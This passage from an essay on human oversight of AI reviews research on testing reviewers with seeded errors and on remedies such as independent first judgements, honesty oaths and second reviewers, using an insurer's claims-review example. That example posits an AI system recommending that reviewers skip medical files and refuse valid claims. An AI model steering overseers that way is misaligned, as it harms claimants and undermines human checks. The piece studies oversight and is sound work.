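Judging individual reviewers would take far longer. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required about 100 test images per screener. When a score has consequences for someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images. A claims reviewer who met one seeded case every four days would need more than a year and a half to reach 100. The insurer can use a test of this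 size to find out whether its pay scheme weakens review, but not to decide fairly which reviewers to discipline.

### Consent and the effect of knowing

Dong and colleagues told their experts that the AI could be wrong but not that some scores had been deliberately altered. Withholding this is defensible in a short experiment if participants learn the truth afterwards, but it is harder to justify at work, where people can't easily withdraw and may lose pay or their jobs. An employer can tell staff in advance that seeded cases will appear, what the results will affect and how to challenge a result, without revealing which cases are seeded. Airport screeners know they are tested this way, and under EU rules those who score too low must retrain and pass an exam before they resume screening.

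Fairness also depends on working conditions. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, and slowing the AI system or adding staff when the queue exceeds it. If a reviewer misses seeded errors because she has ten minutes for an hour's reading, the result shows that the schedule is impossible. Time spent on seeded cases should count towards her target, or the test will penalise careful reading. The system must remove a seeded refusal from the queue whatever she decides, so that no real person receives it.

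Reviewers who know about the tests may be more careful, especially when they stand to gain, because they risk being caught. The results would then understate the problem in untested work. However, knowing in general that they are being evaluated does not guarantee that reviewers will be careful. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and still approved most of the dangerous commands.

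Seeding should also make reviewers more suspicious, because it makes bad proposals more common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people became less likely to report a target when targets were rare. The added suspicion helps while the seeding continues, but reviewers may do worse once a test ends. Testers comparing conditions should seed each at the same rate.

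Reviewers need to be tested more than once, because they change with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 11,429 code reviews by 400 people who reviewed repeatedly. As they gained experience, they approved more of the AI agents' code, while their approval of code written by people fell. The reviewers may have become lax, or the agents may have improved. Planting faults of constant difficulty in the code would help to show which, because improvements in the agents would not make those faults harder to catch.

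### What researchers have tested the remedies on

Six remedies are plausible, but none appears to have been tested directly on reviewers who gained by approving an AI system's improper proposals. Telling people that an AI had written dishonest advice did not weaken the advice's effect, so source labels are not among the six.

| Remedy | Tested on self-serving choices? | Tested on AI proposals? |
|---|---|---|
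| Removing the reviewer's gain | Yes | Partly: whether people opened explanations |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | No | Yes, for accuracy only |
| Honesty oaths | Yes, on false income reports | No |
| Specific prohibitions | Yes, as the wording of an oath | No |
| Named accountability | Only indirectly | No |
| Second reviewers | No | Yes, for accuracy only |

### Removing the reviewer's gain

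Removing the reviewer's personal gain directly addresses the most likely cause. Exley and Kessler's meaningless zero lost its effect once neither option paid the participants, and Chan's loan officers opened more explanations when their pay did not depend on repayment. But neither experiment compared how often reviewers approved improper proposals with and without a personal gain.

The usual way of paying participants helps explain this gap. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 experiments on decisions made with AI. Most described a flat payment or a flat payment plus a bonus, and the bonuses quoted in the review mostly reward good performance. Such schemes give participants no financial reason to accept an answer they know is wrong.

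Removing the claims reviewer's gain would mean counting the hour she spends on a medical file as work done and dropping any target that rewards agreement with the system. She would still want to avoid tedious work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted a clear role and a meaningful contribution to the grading, neither of which a change in pay would provide.

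### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's recommendation can't use it as an excuse for that first decision. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this approach called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

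This amounts to a majority vote among two people and a machine. If people are right with probability p, the machine is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

p × q + p × (1 − q) × p + (1 − p) × q × p

With p at 75% and q at 80%, the result is about 86%, which is better than either the person or the machine alone.

Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure using existing data, so nobody in the research worked under it. They took ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and the risk of rearrest. They combined the AI's answers with answers that people had given without AI help, then compared the accuracy of the results with that of people who had received AI advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a tie-breaker in 22%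 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

But the improvement came from cases in which the AI was right. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with AI advice in those cases, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The tree did better on average because the AI was right 77% of the time, but an overseer's main job is to catch the AI's errors in the other 23%.

Much of this weakness comes from the voting rule, under which a wrong AI answer prevails unless both people reject it. Suppose two people review claims independently, and each would wrongly refuse 20% of valid ones. If the AI recommends refusing a valid claim, the chance that at least one reviewer agrees is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. A single independent reviewer with the final say would wrongly refuse the claim only 20% of the time.

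An employer can have reviewers make an independent first judgement without counting the machine's recommendation as a vote. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, and that the organisation track how often the two disagree. People tend to stand by a first judgement. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people with AI advice kept their own correct answer about 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed.

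This could help the claims reviewer for a reason that the accuracy research does not test. If she has to read the file before she can see the recommendation, she has already spent the hour, so a suggestion to skip the file can no longer save her time. She loses this protection if she enters a careless first judgement just to see the recommendation, and it would not remove the incentive created by a bonus for refusing claims.

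### Oaths and prohibitions

Honesty oaths have the best evidence on self-serving lies. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths with 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their income and paid tax on the amount they reported, so they kept more money if they underreported it. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of income that people declared, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved tax evasion.

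The oaths produced an average gain of 3.9 points, according to IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025), but their wording made a large difference. The most effective oath named the exact behaviour required, which was honestly reporting the income from the sorting task. Appeals to morality or to responsibility towards others did surprisingly little. Having people retype the oath instead of ticking a box strengthened two of the oaths, including the most effective one.

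An insurer could therefore ask the reviewer to type "I have read this claimant's medical file" before she confirms a refusal. A general promise to act with integrity would probably achieve less, because a reviewer who had read only a three-line summary could more easily convince herself that she had kept it. But participants in the tax game took an oath once, while a reviewer might type hers eight times a day until it became routine. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs without much thought. Nobody has tested whether oaths still work after months of repetition, or when an AI recommends breaking them.

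The second most effective oath stated that misreporting income was forbidden. This is the best evidence here for specific prohibitions, though it can't separate the effect of the prohibition from that of making a promise. Engelmann and colleagues' experiment also suggests that specific wording helps, since people cheated less when the slider explicitly labelled cheating as cheating. "Do not refuse a claim unless you have opened the medical file" should leave less room for excuses than "consult the file where appropriate". But a prohibition covers only what its author foresaw, and the claims reviewer may already know the rule she is tempted to break.

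### Named accountability and second reviewers

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to link every AI agent to a named person who is accountable for its configuration and behaviour. If the claims system keeps recommending that reviewers skip files, that person has to explain why, rather than the reviewers. The advice is sensible, but they report no test of its effect on approvals.

Putting the reviewer's own name on a refusal matters only if someone later examines the decision. Cigna's doctors signed their refusals, but few patients appealed. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, when people themselves reported die rolls that could be checked, nearly all were honest. This fits the idea that checks encourage honesty, but the researchers did not compare checkable reports with private ones. Regularly auditing randomly chosen refusals and sending the reviewer the results would make her signature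 matter more.

A second reviewer can help by catching what a colleague missed and by having no reason to want the same answer. Berger and colleagues' results bear only on the first of these. When the first person was a poor performer, the tree was 17 points more accurate than that person with AI advice if the tie-breaker was a high performer, but about a point less accurate if the tie-breaker was another poor performer. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for the disputed cases.

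For a self-serving proposal, the second reviewer's incentives may matter as much as her skill. In the invented example, reviewers with a personal benefit approved 35% of bad proposals. If two of them had to approve each refusal and judged independently, only about 12% of the bad proposals (0.35²) would get through, and they would still approve about 90% of the good ones. But colleagues who work towards the same target are unlikely to judge independently, and each may count on the other to have read the file. The figure would then be between 12% and 35%. A second reviewer from a department that gains nothing from fast refusals should do better, and she should decide before she sees her colleague's answer. A machine reviewer would not share the target, but its review would be only as reliable as its own standards.

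An insurer could use the same seeded cases to compare these remedies. It could randomly assign some teams to a new arrangement, leave the others as they are, and measure how often each group approves good and bad proposals. If a remedy cut false approvals from 35% to 20%, about 135 independent judgements of bad proposals in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The insurer could use the criterion to check whether reviewers had become less ready to approve proposals in general, and the sensitivity to check whether they had become better at telling bad proposals from good ones.
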